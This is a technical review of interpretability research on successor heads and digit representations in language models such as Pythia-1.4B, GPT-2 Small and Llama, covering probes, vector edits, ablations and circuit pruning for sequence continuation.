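Levy and Geva (2024) pointed out in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that the work on mod-10 features had covered only the units digit. They trained probes to map every digit of numbers up to 2,000, written in many different bases, to a point on a circle. In base 10, the probes recovered all the digits correctly 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, another open model. In most other bases, accuracy was about 20 per cent or lower, although base 5 did better than the rest.

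Llama 3 gives each number up to 999 a single token, so its input doesn't separate 375 into 3, 7 and 5. Mistral's tokenizer does split numbers into digits, and the result was nearly the same. The last-digit features that *Successor Heads* found are therefore probably part of a fuller decimal representation, at least in these later models. The last digit is the most useful part for succession, because adding one changes only that digit nine times out of ten.

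### Reading a digit and using it

Levy and Geva also tested whether the model uses the digits that their probes could read. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers by repeating the number. In the third layer, they edited the number's vector along the probe's two directions to move one digit halfway round the circle. Editing the tens digit this way should turn 375 into 325.

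Editing the hundreds digit made the model produce exactly the intended number in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for the tens and 15 per cent for the units. In about half of all cases the answer came close, for instance with the edited digit off by one. The approach used in earlier work, editing along a single straight direction for the number's size, produced the exact number less than 1 per cent of the time. The circular directions therefore affect the output, but much less than the probes' 91 per cent accuracy might suggest. Levy and Geva suggest the effect may be weak because the model also holds the number in a second form, or because some of the information has already moved to other positions before the third layer.

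A similar gap may exist in Pythia-1.4B. The probe's 94 correct tokens show that the last digit can be read out in a form common to several sequences, but not that L12H0 reads it. The autoencoder evidence is slightly stronger, since f0 to f9 do change what the head writes. A more direct test is to replace one of these features with another inside a token's vector and see whether the head then steps to a different place in the sequence.

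## Editing a token's position in its sequence

If MLP0 stores a token's position separately from its sequence, researchers should be able to change one and keep the other, turning "March" into "May" or into "3". *Successor Heads* describes two attempts at this in Pythia-1.4B. In one, the researchers trained linear maps to move a token's whole position into another sequence. In the other, they replaced a single mod-10 feature and left the rest of the vector unchanged.

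### An index part and a domain part

Let r(i, s) stand for the MLP0 output for the i-th element of sequence s, so that r(3, months) is the vector for "March". The hypothesis is

r(i, s) = a(i) + b(s)

The index vector a(i) depends only on a token's position in its sequence, and the domain vector b(s) depends only on which sequence it is in. "March" would share a(3) with "3" and b(months) with "May".

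The hypothesis that a token's vector is the sum of a part for its sequence and a part a(n) for its position n goes beyond what the last-digit probe could show. If it held exactly, subtracting the vector for "February" from the vector for "March" would cancel the months part and leave a(3) − a(2). The same subtraction with "3" and "2", or with "Wednesday" and "Tuesday", would give the same result, so adding that one vector would move the second element of every sequence to the third.

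To test it, the researchers trained two matrices, an index projection π_N and a domain projection π_D, under the constraint

π_N + π_D = I

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The two outputs for any one token therefore add up to its original vector, and whatever π_N discards has to turn up in π_D. The researchers then built a new vector from the index part of one token and the domain part of another:

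r̂(i, t) = π_N r(i, s) + π_D r(j, t)

With "March" as the first token and "7" as the second, the result should match the vector for "3".

Checking the match requires a way to turn a vector back into a token. Decoding an MLP0 output directly tends to give a word that often comes next, such as "time" after "first", and not the token itself. The researchers therefore trained another linear map, π_O, which converts MLP0 outputs into the form that the unembedding matrix expects. The resulting decoding function

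d(x) = W_U π_O x

recovered the right token for 97.4 per cent of 1,000 tokens that they had kept out of its training.

With the decoder fixed, they trained π_N and π_D to make this sum small:

‖r̂ − r‖² + CE(d(r̂), target token) + CE(W_U W_OV r̂, W_U W_OV r)

Here r is the real vector for the target token, and CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how far one set of predictions is from another. The squared distance is small when the built vector is close to r. The middle term is small when the built vector decodes to the right token. The last term is small when the successor head, L12H0, makes similar predictions from the built vector and from r.

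None of these terms forces π_N or π_D to be a projection in the strict sense, meaning that applying the map twice gives the same result as applying it once. The paper uses "index space" to mean whatever π_N keeps, which need not be a set of dimensions that the model reserves for position.

### Transfer to Roman numerals

The researchers trained the maps for ten epochs on pairs of tokens from the succession dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. The decoder's accuracy was 1.00, but this was a limited test because they held out pairs, not tokens. The training had probably included most of the same tokens in other combinations, and π_N alone has about 4.2 million adjustable numbers for a dataset of 1,041 tokens.

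Roman numerals were a harder test because the succession dataset contains none. The researchers combined the index part of each numeral from I to XII with the domain part of the first element of each of the eight sequences. "II" with "Monday" decoded to "Tuesday", "IV" with "January" to "April", and "VI" with "first" to "sixth". The paper reports that every prediction was right except those for I, V and X.

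The Roman numerals I, V and X are also the ninth, 22nd and 24th letters of the alphabet, and π_N seems to have treated them as letters. Combined with "1", they gave 9, 22 and 24. No weekday or month has position 22, and V gave "Tuesday" and "February", which are both in position 2, the last digit of 22. It also gave "second" among the words from "first" to "tenth". X gave "fourth" there, as expected from 24, but it gave "December" among the months. Much of what π_N carries from one sequence to another may therefore be the last digit, which would fit with the mod-10 features.

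The paper also makes an informal observation about words that don't belong to a sequence. Combining the index part of "triangle" with the domain part of "1" gave a result that decoded to 3, and doing the same with "week" gave 7. The paper doesn't report how many words failed, so these two examples don't show how general the effect is.

### Giving the recombined vectors to the head

The researchers built the decoder themselves, so a component that the model itself uses gives a better test of whether the recombined vectors resemble real ones. They passed the vectors through L12H0 and checked whether the head's top token was the successor of the target. It was for 90 per cent of the held-out pairs and 12.5 per cent of the Roman numeral combinations. The Roman numeral result is far above the 0.1 per cent that random guessing among the dataset's tokens would give, but well below the decoder's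 result on the same vectors.

These combinations are from the paper's tables:

| Index from | Domain from | Decoder's top token | Head's top token | Correct successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| IV | January | April | May | May |
| VI | first | sixth | seventh | seventh |
| VI | one | six | seventh | seven |
| VI | 1 | 6 | VII | 7 |
| VI | Monday | Saturday | VII | Sunday |
| VII | January | July | CS | August |

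The decoder is right in every row. The head, L12H0, often gets the position right and the sequence wrong, as when it turns a vector that should mean "six" into "seventh". Twice it writes "VII", the successor of "VI", the numeral that supplied the index. Evidently the index part of "VI" still carries some trace of being a Roman numeral, which affects the head but not the decoder. The errors don't seem to come from an inability to handle Roman numerals, since the successor heads of all the Pythia models that the researchers tested scored high on ordinary ones.

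*Successor Heads* reaches much the same conclusion, that π_N captures "slightly more than just the numeric subspace". One of two possible explanations is that the hypothesis is true but the maps are imperfect. The maps' training included no Roman numerals, so π_N could not learn which directions mark a token as Roman and should go to π_D. If so, the 12.5 per cent is weak evidence about how the model represents position.

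The other is that the hypothesis leaves something out, and the true form is closer to

r(i, s) = a(i) + b(s) + c(i, s)

where c(i, s) is specific to one element of one sequence, such as whatever distinguishes "May" from a generic fifth month. No pair of maps could recover c(i, s) from two other tokens. The 90 per cent figure gives this some support, because the loss penalised wrong behaviour by the head on exactly these sequences and a tenth of the pairs still failed. Even so, the maps may not be to blame for the whole tenth, since the head does not always put the right token first when it reads unedited vectors either.

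A linear map can take a token's position from one sequence and combine it with another sequence, including one the map wasn't trained on, well enough for a linear decoder to identify the resulting token. But the model's own successor head uses more of the vector than the decoder does, and for that head the recombined vectors are often poor substitutes for real token vectors. The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than a clean split between position and sequence.

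### Replacing one last digit with another

The researchers' other edit used the mod-10 features, f0 to f9. It resembles the well-known arithmetic on word vectors in which "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" comes out near "Queen". Start with the vector for "fifth", take away some of the feature for a last digit of 5, and add the same amount of the feature for 7:

MLP0("fifth") − k f5 + k f7

If the features work as supposed, L12H0 should respond to the result as it does to "seventh" and favour "eighth", which it did. As in the successor score, "eighth" only had to rank above the other words from "first" to "tenth".

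The number k sets the size of the edit. The features are directions with length 1, so they give no indication of how much of f5 the vector for "fifth" contains. The researchers estimated it with a dot product:

k = λ · (MLP0("fifth") · f5)

When λ is 1, subtracting k f5 removes exactly the vector's component along f5, and adding k f7 adds a component of equal length along f7. A smaller λ might not change the position, while a larger one might damage the information about which sequence the token belongs to. The researchers tried values from 0 to 3, looking for one that moved the head's top token to a new position in the same sequence.

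A λ of 1 worked for every sequence except the months, which needed 2. At that value, the edit subtracts the old feature twice, so the vector ends up pointing as strongly away from the feature as it had pointed towards it. Perhaps a λ of 1 is too weak for months because the mod-10 features account for less of a month's position than of a number's. The researchers chose λ by checking whether edits worked, which probably inflates the success rates below slightly.

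They applied the edit to whole ranges of tokens with each of the ten features as the target. When the target digit was larger than the token's own last digit, the edit succeeded 89 per cent of the time for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months. Guessing would succeed about one time in twelve for months and much less often for numbers. Three other randomly chosen ranges of numbers and the words from "zero" to "nine" gave similar results.

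These edits, unlike the probe, test how the head uses a last digit. A direction learned mostly from numerals changed the head's output for words such as "fifth" and in about half of the month edits.

### Where the edits fail

Edits towards a smaller digit mostly failed. None succeeded in the paper's table for 20 to 29, and changing "March" to end in 1 or 2 also went badly. In the paper's example for numbers, replacing f5 with f3 in the vector for 35 should make it act like 33, but the head gave a high logit to 43 instead of the 33 the researchers expected. Strictly, the head should output the successor, so the numbers to compare would be 34 and 44; the paper may be giving the edited number rather than the head's output. On either reading, the last digit is right and the tens digit is one too high. The same jump of ten occurred in two thirds of the downward edits between 20 and 29.

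The cause is the head's greater-than bias, which the mod-10 features do not share. When the researchers fed only these features to the head, the logits showed no preference for higher numbers. The edit therefore changes the last digit but not the information that the number is about 35, so the head favours numbers above 35 with the new ending. The paper lists this as a limitation, because the head must be using numerical information that the ten features do not capture.

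The step from 29 to 30 shows why the head needs information beyond the last digit. The feature for a last digit of 9 makes the head favour every number that ends in 0, including 10, 20, 30 and 40. Copying the tens digit from the input would not help, because it would select 20. The head could in principle do the equivalent of carrying a one into the tens column, as a person would, but it could also manage without carrying. If it lowers the scores of numbers below 29 and scores near numbers higher than distant ones, then 10 and 20 are ruled out and 30 scores higher than 40.

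The results for 20 to 29 fit this simpler account. In most rows, changing the last digit to 9 succeeded. Under the test's definition of success, this means that a vector made from 24, for example, led the head to 30, even though the edit targeted only the last digit. An ending of 0 and a preference for the next number above 24 with that ending would be enough to produce this result. The same combination produces the wrong answers when the target digit is smaller. It can't explain every result, since a few upward edits also failed.

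The features could not steer the head on weekdays or letters. When the researchers fed f0 to f9 to the head, the logits for these tokens showed no clear pattern of each feature favouring the next element. Three of the last-digit probe's eight errors were also weekdays ("Friday", "Saturday" and "Sunday"), and two more were months ("January" and "December"). The trouble with "January" comes from f1 behaving like "November", the other month whose position ends in 1.

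The Roman numeral experiment shows that weekdays do share some representation of position with other sequences, because "II" with "Monday" decoded to "Tuesday" and "VI" to "Saturday". However, the researchers trained π_N on weekdays along with everything else, while numbers dominated the autoencoder's training. The failure with weekdays may therefore reflect what the autoencoder learned more than what MLP0 contains. It still shows that the ten features do not fully explain how the head finds the next element, because the head also handles sequences that these features cannot influence.

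### Whether the operation transfers

All of these edits change the element but not the operation, because the OV matrix is fixed. Two later studies examined whether a model represents the operation itself, "take the next one", independently of the particular symbols.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how models infer a rule from a few examples. Their main task used random tokens in the pattern ABA, where the third token repeats the first, or ABB, where it repeats the second. Given two complete examples and the first two tokens of a third, Llama-3.1 70B produced the correct final token 95 per cent of the time. The tokens were chosen at random, so the model could not have relied on having seen them together in training.

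They looked for the responsible heads by patching. They built pairs of prompts that used the same tokens in different roles, copied a head's output from one prompt into the other, and measured how far the logits moved towards the answer implied by the new role. They found that heads in early layers encode the role a token plays in its example, heads in middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in late layers fetch the token that fills that role.

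Yang and colleagues then repeated the patching on letter-string analogies, in which the relation between the letters was either successor or predecessor. The classic example asks what "ijk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". They found the same three stages. A head's importance in the successor version correlated moderately to highly with its importance in the predecessor version, and also with its importance for ABA and ABB. The correlations were lower, and sometimes negative, for analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. Yang and colleagues say in their conference slides that different tasks may use different heads.

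This is evidence that models handle "next letter" and "previous letter" with mechanisms they also use for rules that don't involve order. It is weaker evidence about how they get from one letter to the next. A late head that retrieves a token from the prompt can complete an ABA pattern, but if the answer is a letter that isn't in the prompt, another component has to produce it. A successor head could do that. Results from GPT-2 models suggest that the two mechanisms are separate, because head 9.1 in GPT-2 Small moves from one weekday or month to the next, yet Yang and colleagues found no robust sign of the early-layer heads in these models. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found that small-scale training can also produce the early-layer heads, but in a task about which token repeats, not about order.

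The abstraction was also incomplete, as with the leak of Roman numerals through π_N, because the outputs of the early and middle heads still carried some information about the specific tokens. But a classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB scored above 98 per cent on prompts with entirely new tokens, so some part of each output represents the rule in general form.

### A pre-specified test between numbers and letters

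A direct test would take the difference between two operations in one sequence and apply it in another. Shan ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model trained to follow instructions, in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (August 2026). The three sequences were the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and the 16 four-digit binary strings. Shan prompted the model for a symbol's successor, predecessor or mirror image (position x becomes 15 − x), with the successor and predecessor wrapping around at the ends.

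For each starting symbol x, Shan recorded the model's internal vector at the point where the answer begins, once for each operation, and took the difference:

Δ(x) = h(predecessor, x) − h(successor, x)

Shan then added Δ(x) to the corresponding vector for a symbol in another set, pairing each x with the symbol five places further on so that the edit could not simply copy over an answer. For example, Shan added the difference for the integer 3 in a prompt that asked for the successor of "i", which is number 8 counting from "a" as 0. The unedited model should answer "j". If the difference carries the change of operation and not just the answer for 3, the edited model's answer should shift towards "h".

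Shan scored each edit by how far it moved the model's preference from "j" to "h". A score of 0 means the edited model prefers "j" as much as before, and 1 means it prefers "h" as much as if the prompt had asked for the predecessor. Shan compared each edit with 32 random vectors of the same length and with a difference from the wrong pair of operations. Edits that should do nothing, such as replacing a vector with itself, had no effect.

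Before looking at the final data, Shan fixed a list of 36 candidates, covering every combination of two prompt wordings, three pairs of symbol sets and six ordered changes of operation. A candidate had to pass two separate rounds, with a correction for the number of candidates. Five passed the first round and three passed the second. The only one to pass both was the change from successor to predecessor between integers and letters, in prompts that spelled out the procedure.

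For that candidate, the edits moved the model 55 per cent of the way, with a 95 per cent interval from 46 to 65. Random vectors had almost no effect. Using the difference from the wrong pair of operations moved the model 29 per cent of the way, so about half of the effect does not depend on having the right operation. The right operation's advantage over the wrong one was 37 percentage points from integers to letters but only 16 from letters to integers.

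Only one of the 36 candidates succeeded, but the other 35 were not all failures of transfer, because a candidate reached the causal test only if the model could already do the tasks with near-perfect accuracy. Only six qualified in the second round. The closest result to a failure on succession was the reverse edit, from predecessor to successor, with the same symbols and wording as the successful edit. It passed the first round but missed the threshold in the second, with a corrected p-value of 0.097. In the other wording, the edit from successor to predecessor passed only the second round, and Shan's rules excluded it.

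Shan then reran the successful candidate with different software and got the same numbers, which rules out some programming errors but is not a replication on new data or another model. The record of what Shan decided in advance is private, so outsiders can't check it. The edits also change the model's whole vector in layers 20 and 21, counting from zero, after the model has read an explicit instruction. They do not show which heads or MLPs produced the difference, or whether any of them was a successor head.

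## What a successor head does on ordinary text

Weight tests, probes and edited vectors all use tokens that researchers chose because they belong to a sequence. Most text contains few such tokens, yet a head runs at every position. Gould, Ong and colleagues therefore also studied Pythia-1.4B's successor head, L12H0, on 128 random passages of 512 tokens each from the Pile, the large public collection of web pages, books, code and academic papers used to train the Pythia models. They measured how much the head helped to predict each next token, then sorted the places where it helped by what it seemed to be doing.

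Succession, or stepping to the next element, accounted for 38.2 per cent of the head's usefulness in these passages. This was the largest single share, but most of its usefulness came from other behaviour.

### Measuring the head's help

The researchers mean-ablated L12H0, counting only its direct effect on the logits, and measured the change in loss at each position. Loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. Suppose that token is "Tuesday", and the model gives it a probability of 0.5 with the head in place and 0.25 without it. Removing the head raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.39, so the head reduced the loss by 0.69 at that position.

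A loss-reducing case is a position where L12H0 lowers the loss in this way, by any amount. A winning case is a position where it lowers the loss more than any of the model's 383 other heads does. Winning cases show where the model relies on L12H0 more than on any other head, but they miss positions where several heads share a job and another head does slightly more of it.

Both groups leave out the positions where the head made the prediction worse. If a text goes from "16" to "43" and the head makes "17" more likely, that position isn't counted in the shares. The shares therefore describe how the head helps rather than everything it does.

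### Four behaviours

The researchers coded each case by comparing the tokens that the head attended to most with the token that came next.

| Behaviour | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | One of the five most-attended tokens belongs to an ordinal sequence, and the next token is its successor | attends to "Sun", next is "Mon" |
| Acronym | The next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the most-attended token | attends to "Defense", next is "OSD" |
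| Copying | The next token has already appeared and is among the five most-attended tokens | attends to "Aug", next is "Aug" |
| Greater-than | Succession does not apply, but the next token comes later in a sequence than one of the five most-attended tokens | attends to "first", next is "third" |

When "Office of the Secretary of Defense" is spelled out in a document, "(OSD)" often follows immediately. This counts as an acronym case only if the head attends mainly to "Defense" at the opening bracket.

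Real text can call for several of these behaviours within a few words. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) shows a passage from a sports schedule in which "Sun Aug 16: Texas Tech at McGill" is followed by the same fixture on "Mon Aug 17". Under the rules for L12H0, going from "Sun" to "Mon" and from "16" to "17" would be succession, and repeating "Aug" would be copying. If the next game had been on 19 August, "19" would have been a greater-than case.

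Some of these rules are easier to match by accident than others. The succession rule requires one specific token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so accidental matches are unlikely outside passages full of numbers. The copying rule is much easier to match by accident because it accepts any of five attended tokens, and commas and words like "the" recur often. The acronym rule checks only one letter, so it can also match by accident. Applying the same rules to a few ordinary heads from the same layer would show how much copying to expect from a head with no special role.

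### The shares and how they depend on the ablation

Succession accounted for 38.2 per cent of the head's reduction in loss. Acronyms, copying and greater-than together accounted for about a third, and the remaining 28.7 per cent fitted none of these four behaviours. These are shares of the loss reduction, not of the number of cases, so a few positions where the head made a large difference can outweigh many where it made a small one.

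The share for succession fell when the researchers changed the ablation:

| Effect measured | Succession's share of the reduced loss |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, mean ablation | 38.2% |
| Direct effect, resampling ablation | 33% |
| Total effect | 27% |
| Indirect effect | about 6% |

Resampling ablation changes the results only slightly. The figure for the indirect effect drops to about 6 per cent, so hardly any of the help L12H0 gives through later components involves predicting a successor. When the head helps with succession, it does so mainly by raising the successor's logit directly, as the weights test assumes.

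The 6 per cent figure might still understate the head's indirect role in sequences. For instance, the head could help a later component recognise that a list is under way, which might then improve the model's prediction of a line break or a full stop. That would not count as succession under the coding rules.

A similar problem affects the 28.7 per cent that the researchers could not categorise. All four rules depend on which tokens the head attends to, but by the thirteenth layer the vector at a position can hold information from elsewhere in the text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe an example from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. One head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a seemingly unrelated "a" earlier in the passage. They found that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced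 "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

A successor head could attend to the full stop after "7" and read information about the 7 from that position. If the model then predicted "8", the head would have performed succession, but the rules would not count it because the head attended to a full stop. Some of the uncategorised share may be succession of this kind, and some may be behaviour that nobody has named. Telling them apart would require decomposing the vectors that the head read.

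### Numbered lists

Numbered lists are among the most common places where ordinary text calls for a successor. In a separate test, the researchers used 64 prompts in which the model had to supply the next number in a list. L12H0 contributed the most of the model's 384 heads on every prompt, which chance cannot explain. The test shows that the head contributes to the model's predictions when a prompt calls for a successor, which its successor score could not establish.

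The head that ranks first contributes at least as much as any other, but the model may still work without it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the right number leads its nearest rival by 9 logits and that L12H0 supplies 1.5 of them, more than any other head. Without the head, the lead would be 7.5 logits. The odds in favour of the right number over that rival would drop from about 8,100 to one to about 1,800 to one, and the model would still get nearly every item right.

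The ranking also covers only attention heads, so it doesn't measure how much the MLPs contribute. Later components may compensate if the head is removed. To find out whether the model depends on the head, researchers have to delete it, let everything after it recompute, and see whether the answer changes.

### One head, several jobs

A component is polysemantic when it has several unrelated functions. *Successor Heads* presents L12H0 as a polysemantic head whose separate functions people can still understand. Besides succession, it shows acronym, greater-than and copying behaviour. The acronym behaviour is the most interesting of these three, because greater-than behaviour is close to succession and copying is common among heads.

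Completing acronyms seems to be a different behaviour from succession. If the head took the D from "Defense" and stepped forward, it would favour acronyms ending in E, but to produce "OSD" it has to keep the D. The same matrix therefore maps the letter "D" to "E" and the word "Defense" to acronyms ending in D.

A single matrix can do both if the two kinds of input point in different directions. In Pythia-1.4B, each head compresses its input to 128 numbers, which leaves room for ten last-digit directions and much else. Luger and colleagues compare heads with neurons more generally. A neuron writes along one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later components need other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write unrelated outputs in distinguishable directions, so a later component can read either of them from that head alone.

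The alternative is that "succession" and "acronym" are two instances of some broader function that nobody has described. Luger and colleagues found signs of both possibilities. One early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was known for tracking how long the current line of text was. On general text, they found that it also linked the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. They plotted the head's internal vectors along the directions in which these varied most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters. For another head, which earlier work had described as picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, the vectors formed a single continuous cloud. Its strongest examples on general text included no multiple-choice questions. It seemed to find whatever the model was about to mention again, and their tentative best guess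 is that it has one broad function.

The same plot for L12H0 would be an easy first check on whether numerals and words like "Defense" form separate groups. Luger and colleagues treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, not proof, because clusters can appear in directions that don't affect the head's behaviour.

Ablation can also help check whether a head does more than one task. Kissane and colleagues suspected that head 10.2 in GPT-2 Small both copied digits from earlier in the text and completed web addresses. They wrote a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, the loss rose most when they removed 10.2. Sets of acronym and list prompts would allow the same comparison for L12H0.

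Whatever the explanation, a high successor score doesn't show that a head is mainly useful for succession. The score covers only ordinal tokens, so a head could get every one of them right and still be more useful for other tasks. Deleting L12H0 to study succession will also make the model worse at acronyms.

### GPT-2 Small's head 9.1

Head 9.1 in GPT-2 Small provides a partial check from a different model and method. Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of each of the model's attention layers, joining the 64-number outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers. Each feature direction therefore splits into 12 slices, one per head. Dividing the length of one head's slice by the sum of all 12 lengths gives a rough measure of how much that head contributes to the feature.

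Kissane and colleagues found features in the layer containing head 9.1 that were active in sequences of numbers, dates and letters. The features drew on earlier items in the sequence and raised the logit of the next one, and their weights indicated that they relied heavily on 9.1. The researchers did not give the autoencoder any information about succession. However, they also did not remove 9.1 to see whether the features disappeared. Their work was not entirely independent of *Successor Heads*, because Arthur Conmy supervised it and had co-written that paper.

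One feature is described as "16 came before, add 1". Its top token was "17", and many of its strongest examples were list items, footnotes or dates where 17 did come next. In others it did not, such as a passage that mentions the 16th century and then the 21st, concerts on 16 and 19 September, and suspects "aged 16 to 43". The feature is evidently active when some later number is likely, and that number is often not 17. This resembles the mixture of succession and greater-than cases in the Pile study.

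The feature is also narrow. It depends on 16, whereas the mod-10 features in Pythia's MLP0 group 6, 16 and 26 together. Luger and colleagues attribute this to the type of autoencoder, in which each feature can write in only one output direction. Succession has to turn 16 into 17 and March into April, so the autoencoder splits it across many features, although it may be better understood as a single behaviour. The narrow feature is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-2 Small itself handles each number separately.

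Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the model's 144 heads. All ten were related for only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90 per cent of heads have more than one role. By that standard, L12H0's mixture of behaviours is normal. Their table of notable heads does not include 9.1, so it is unclear whether that head also has a second role, such as acronyms. The table does list 1.5, a head in the second layer, for "succession or pairs". Since 9.1 was the only head that ranked the right weekday first on every prompt in the earlier search, 1.5 may detect related items without producing the next one.

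### Matching a pattern and explaining a head

The four behaviours cover 71.3 per cent of the loss that L12H0 saved. McDougall and colleagues concluded that head 10.7, the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small, has one main role across the whole training distribution, and that their account explains 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model. The two percentages may not be directly comparable.

The two percentages measure different things. McDougall and colleagues derived a mechanism from the weights, reduced the head to what that mechanism requires, and measured how much of its effect remained. The 71.3 per cent is only the share of the benefit at positions where attention and the next token fitted a pattern. The head may have helped at some of those positions for another reason. For example, it might attend to both "first" and a nearby noun, and its effect on "second" might come partly from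 the noun.

Examples of a behaviour may also fail to show where it stops. Luger and colleagues understood how their early head joined the two halves of a year, and all their observations were consistent with it working for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they stepped through the years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Random passages would be unlikely to reveal such a limit for L12H0, and 128 passages, about 65,000 tokens in all, contain few examples of the rarer sequences.

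The Pile study examined one head in one model, and the exact shares depend on the sample, the rules and the ablation. Its firmer findings are that succession is the head's largest identifiable function on ordinary text and that the head has other functions as well. A high successor score in GPT-2 Small or Llama-2 does not show how much those models depend on succession in such text.

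## Removing heads and layers from the sequence-continuation circuit

The numbered-list test on Pythia-1.4B did not show whether the model needs its successor head. Lan, Torr and Barez (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, removed components from GPT-2 Small and Llama-2-7B to see which the models need. The paper, the conference version of Lan and Barez's 2023 preprint, reports a successor head in each model, but says that in GPT-2 Small an MLP accounts for most of the step to the next element.

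### Prompts and pruning

The GPT-2 prompts placed a short sequence in ordinary sentences, such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March." A third sentence gave April for another person, and a fourth stopped just before the month, which the model should complete with "May". The numeral and number-word prompts used the same sentences, so "born in February" became "born in 2" for numerals. Every sequence stayed between 1 and 12 to match the months. Each of the three tasks had 1,536 prompts, and on all of them the model gave the right answer at least twice the probability of the wrong one.

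Lan and colleagues made a corrupted version of each prompt by replacing the sequence elements with random ones of the same kind, so that "1 2 3" became "8 1 4", and leaving the other words unchanged. A component's average output over the corrupted prompts therefore still carries the information that the text contains numbers, but not that they are in order.

They measured performance by the logit difference between the correct next element and the last element in the prompt, here "May" and "April". A 35 per cent drop means that the model's preference for "May" over "April" shrank by about a third, not that it got a third of the prompts wrong.

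The pruning began with all 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Starting from the last layer, the researchers replaced each component's output in turn with its average output on corrupted inputs. If performance stayed above 80 per cent of the original, they removed the component permanently; otherwise they restored it. They then went through the remaining components in the opposite direction, and kept alternating until they could remove nothing more. Finally, they tested the connections between the remaining components in a similar way to complete the circuit.

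The order of removal can affect which heads remain. If two heads do the same job and either one is enough, the sweep discards whichever it tests first, and the other then looks indispensable. Removing that remaining head can therefore hurt performance more in the pruned circuit than in the full model. The paper reports both performance drops for GPT-2 Small.

### The steps in GPT-2 Small

Removing head 0.1, 4.4, 7.11 or 9.1 from the pruned circuits reduced performance by more than 20 per cent on every task. Head 0.1 probably has little to do with sequences. Earlier work identified it as a detector of repeated tokens, and these prompts repeat phrases such as "born in".

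The paper arranges the others, along with head 1.5, into stages. Heads 1.5 and 4.4 detect members of a sequence. To distinguish the two heads, the researchers gave the model numerals in random order alongside months in the right order. Head 1.5 attended from each numeral to the other numerals and from each month to the other months. Head 4.4 did this only for the months, so it seems to respond to the order of the items as well as their kind.

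Head 7.11 then brings this information to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. It receives input from 1.5 and 4.4, and from the final word it attends more to recent elements of the sequence than to early ones. It also tends to attend from any token to the one just before it, so its role may not be limited to sequences. Head 9.1 takes input from 4.4 and 7.11, attends strongly only to the latest element, and promotes the element that comes next. MLP 9 follows it in the same layer.

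The table shows how much of the logit difference the model lost when the researchers removed each component. The first number in each cell is for the pruned circuit and the second is for the full model.

| Component removed | Numerals (%) | Number words (%) | Months (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1.5 | 27.8 / 14.3 | 18.7 / 38.0 | not in circuit / 13.2 |
| Head 4.4 | 33.2 / 13.1 | 34.1 / 52.1 | 73.2 / 54.4 |
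| Head 7.11 | 41.6 / 47.2 | 44.8 / 61.5 | 45.4 / 46.6 |
| Head 9.1 | 34.9 / 8.8 | 27.7 / 29.9 | 43.0 / 44.0 |
| MLP 9 | – / 71.3 | – / 84.1 | – / 84.0 |

The main text reports a loss of more than 90 per cent from removing MLP 9, but the appendix it cites gives the lower figures in the table.

Removing head 9.1 from the full model reduces performance on numerals by only 8.8 per cent, about a quarter of the drop in the pruned circuit. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model may have backup routes for numerals that take over when 9.1 is missing, or that 9.1 may itself be a backup that matters only once other components are gone. On months, removing 9.1 has the same effect in the full model and the pruned circuit. Removing head 7.11 reduces performance more than removing 9.1 in every cell of the table, so by this measure the successor head, 9.1, is not the most important head in the circuit.

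The circuits for numerals, number words and months overlap but are not interchangeable. Keeping only the number-word circuit left 87 per cent of performance on numerals and 104 per cent on months, so removing the rest of the model slightly helped on months. Keeping only the months circuit left 44 per cent on numerals and 32 per cent on number words. The researchers also looked at decreasing sequences and the alphabet, and found more differences from the three main tasks than shared parts. The alphabet result fits the earlier finding in *One is 1* that letters depend on a different mix of heads.

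### What head 9.1 writes

Lan and colleagues checked head 9.1 with their own version of the successor score. They passed each token's vector through the head and counted a success if the next element was among the head's top five output tokens, out of the whole vocabulary. *Successor Heads* counts a success only if the successor scores higher than every other member of its own sequence. The newer test is stricter in that unrelated words can outrank the successor, but more lenient in that the successor only has to rank in the top five.

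Head 9.1 scored 87 per cent on the numerals from 1 to 97 and 91 per cent on number words. The average across the model's heads was about 3 per cent for each. For "78", its top three tokens were "79", "80" and "81". The head also scored 59 per cent on a copying test, so it often favours the current number as well as the next one.

The head's top tokens for "six" were "seventh", "eighth" and "seven", in that order. The top token has the right position in the sequence, but it is an ordinal instead of a cardinal. L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B made the same mistake when it turned a recombined vector for "six" into "seventh".

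With months, head 9.1 does not output the next month at all by this test. Instead, it tends to favour the next rank, such as "third" for "February". The paper reports this behaviour in 31 per cent of cases, and no other head in the model does it. In the paper's example for "August", however, the top tokens were "ighth", "eighth" and "ninth", so the month's own rank came ahead of the next one.

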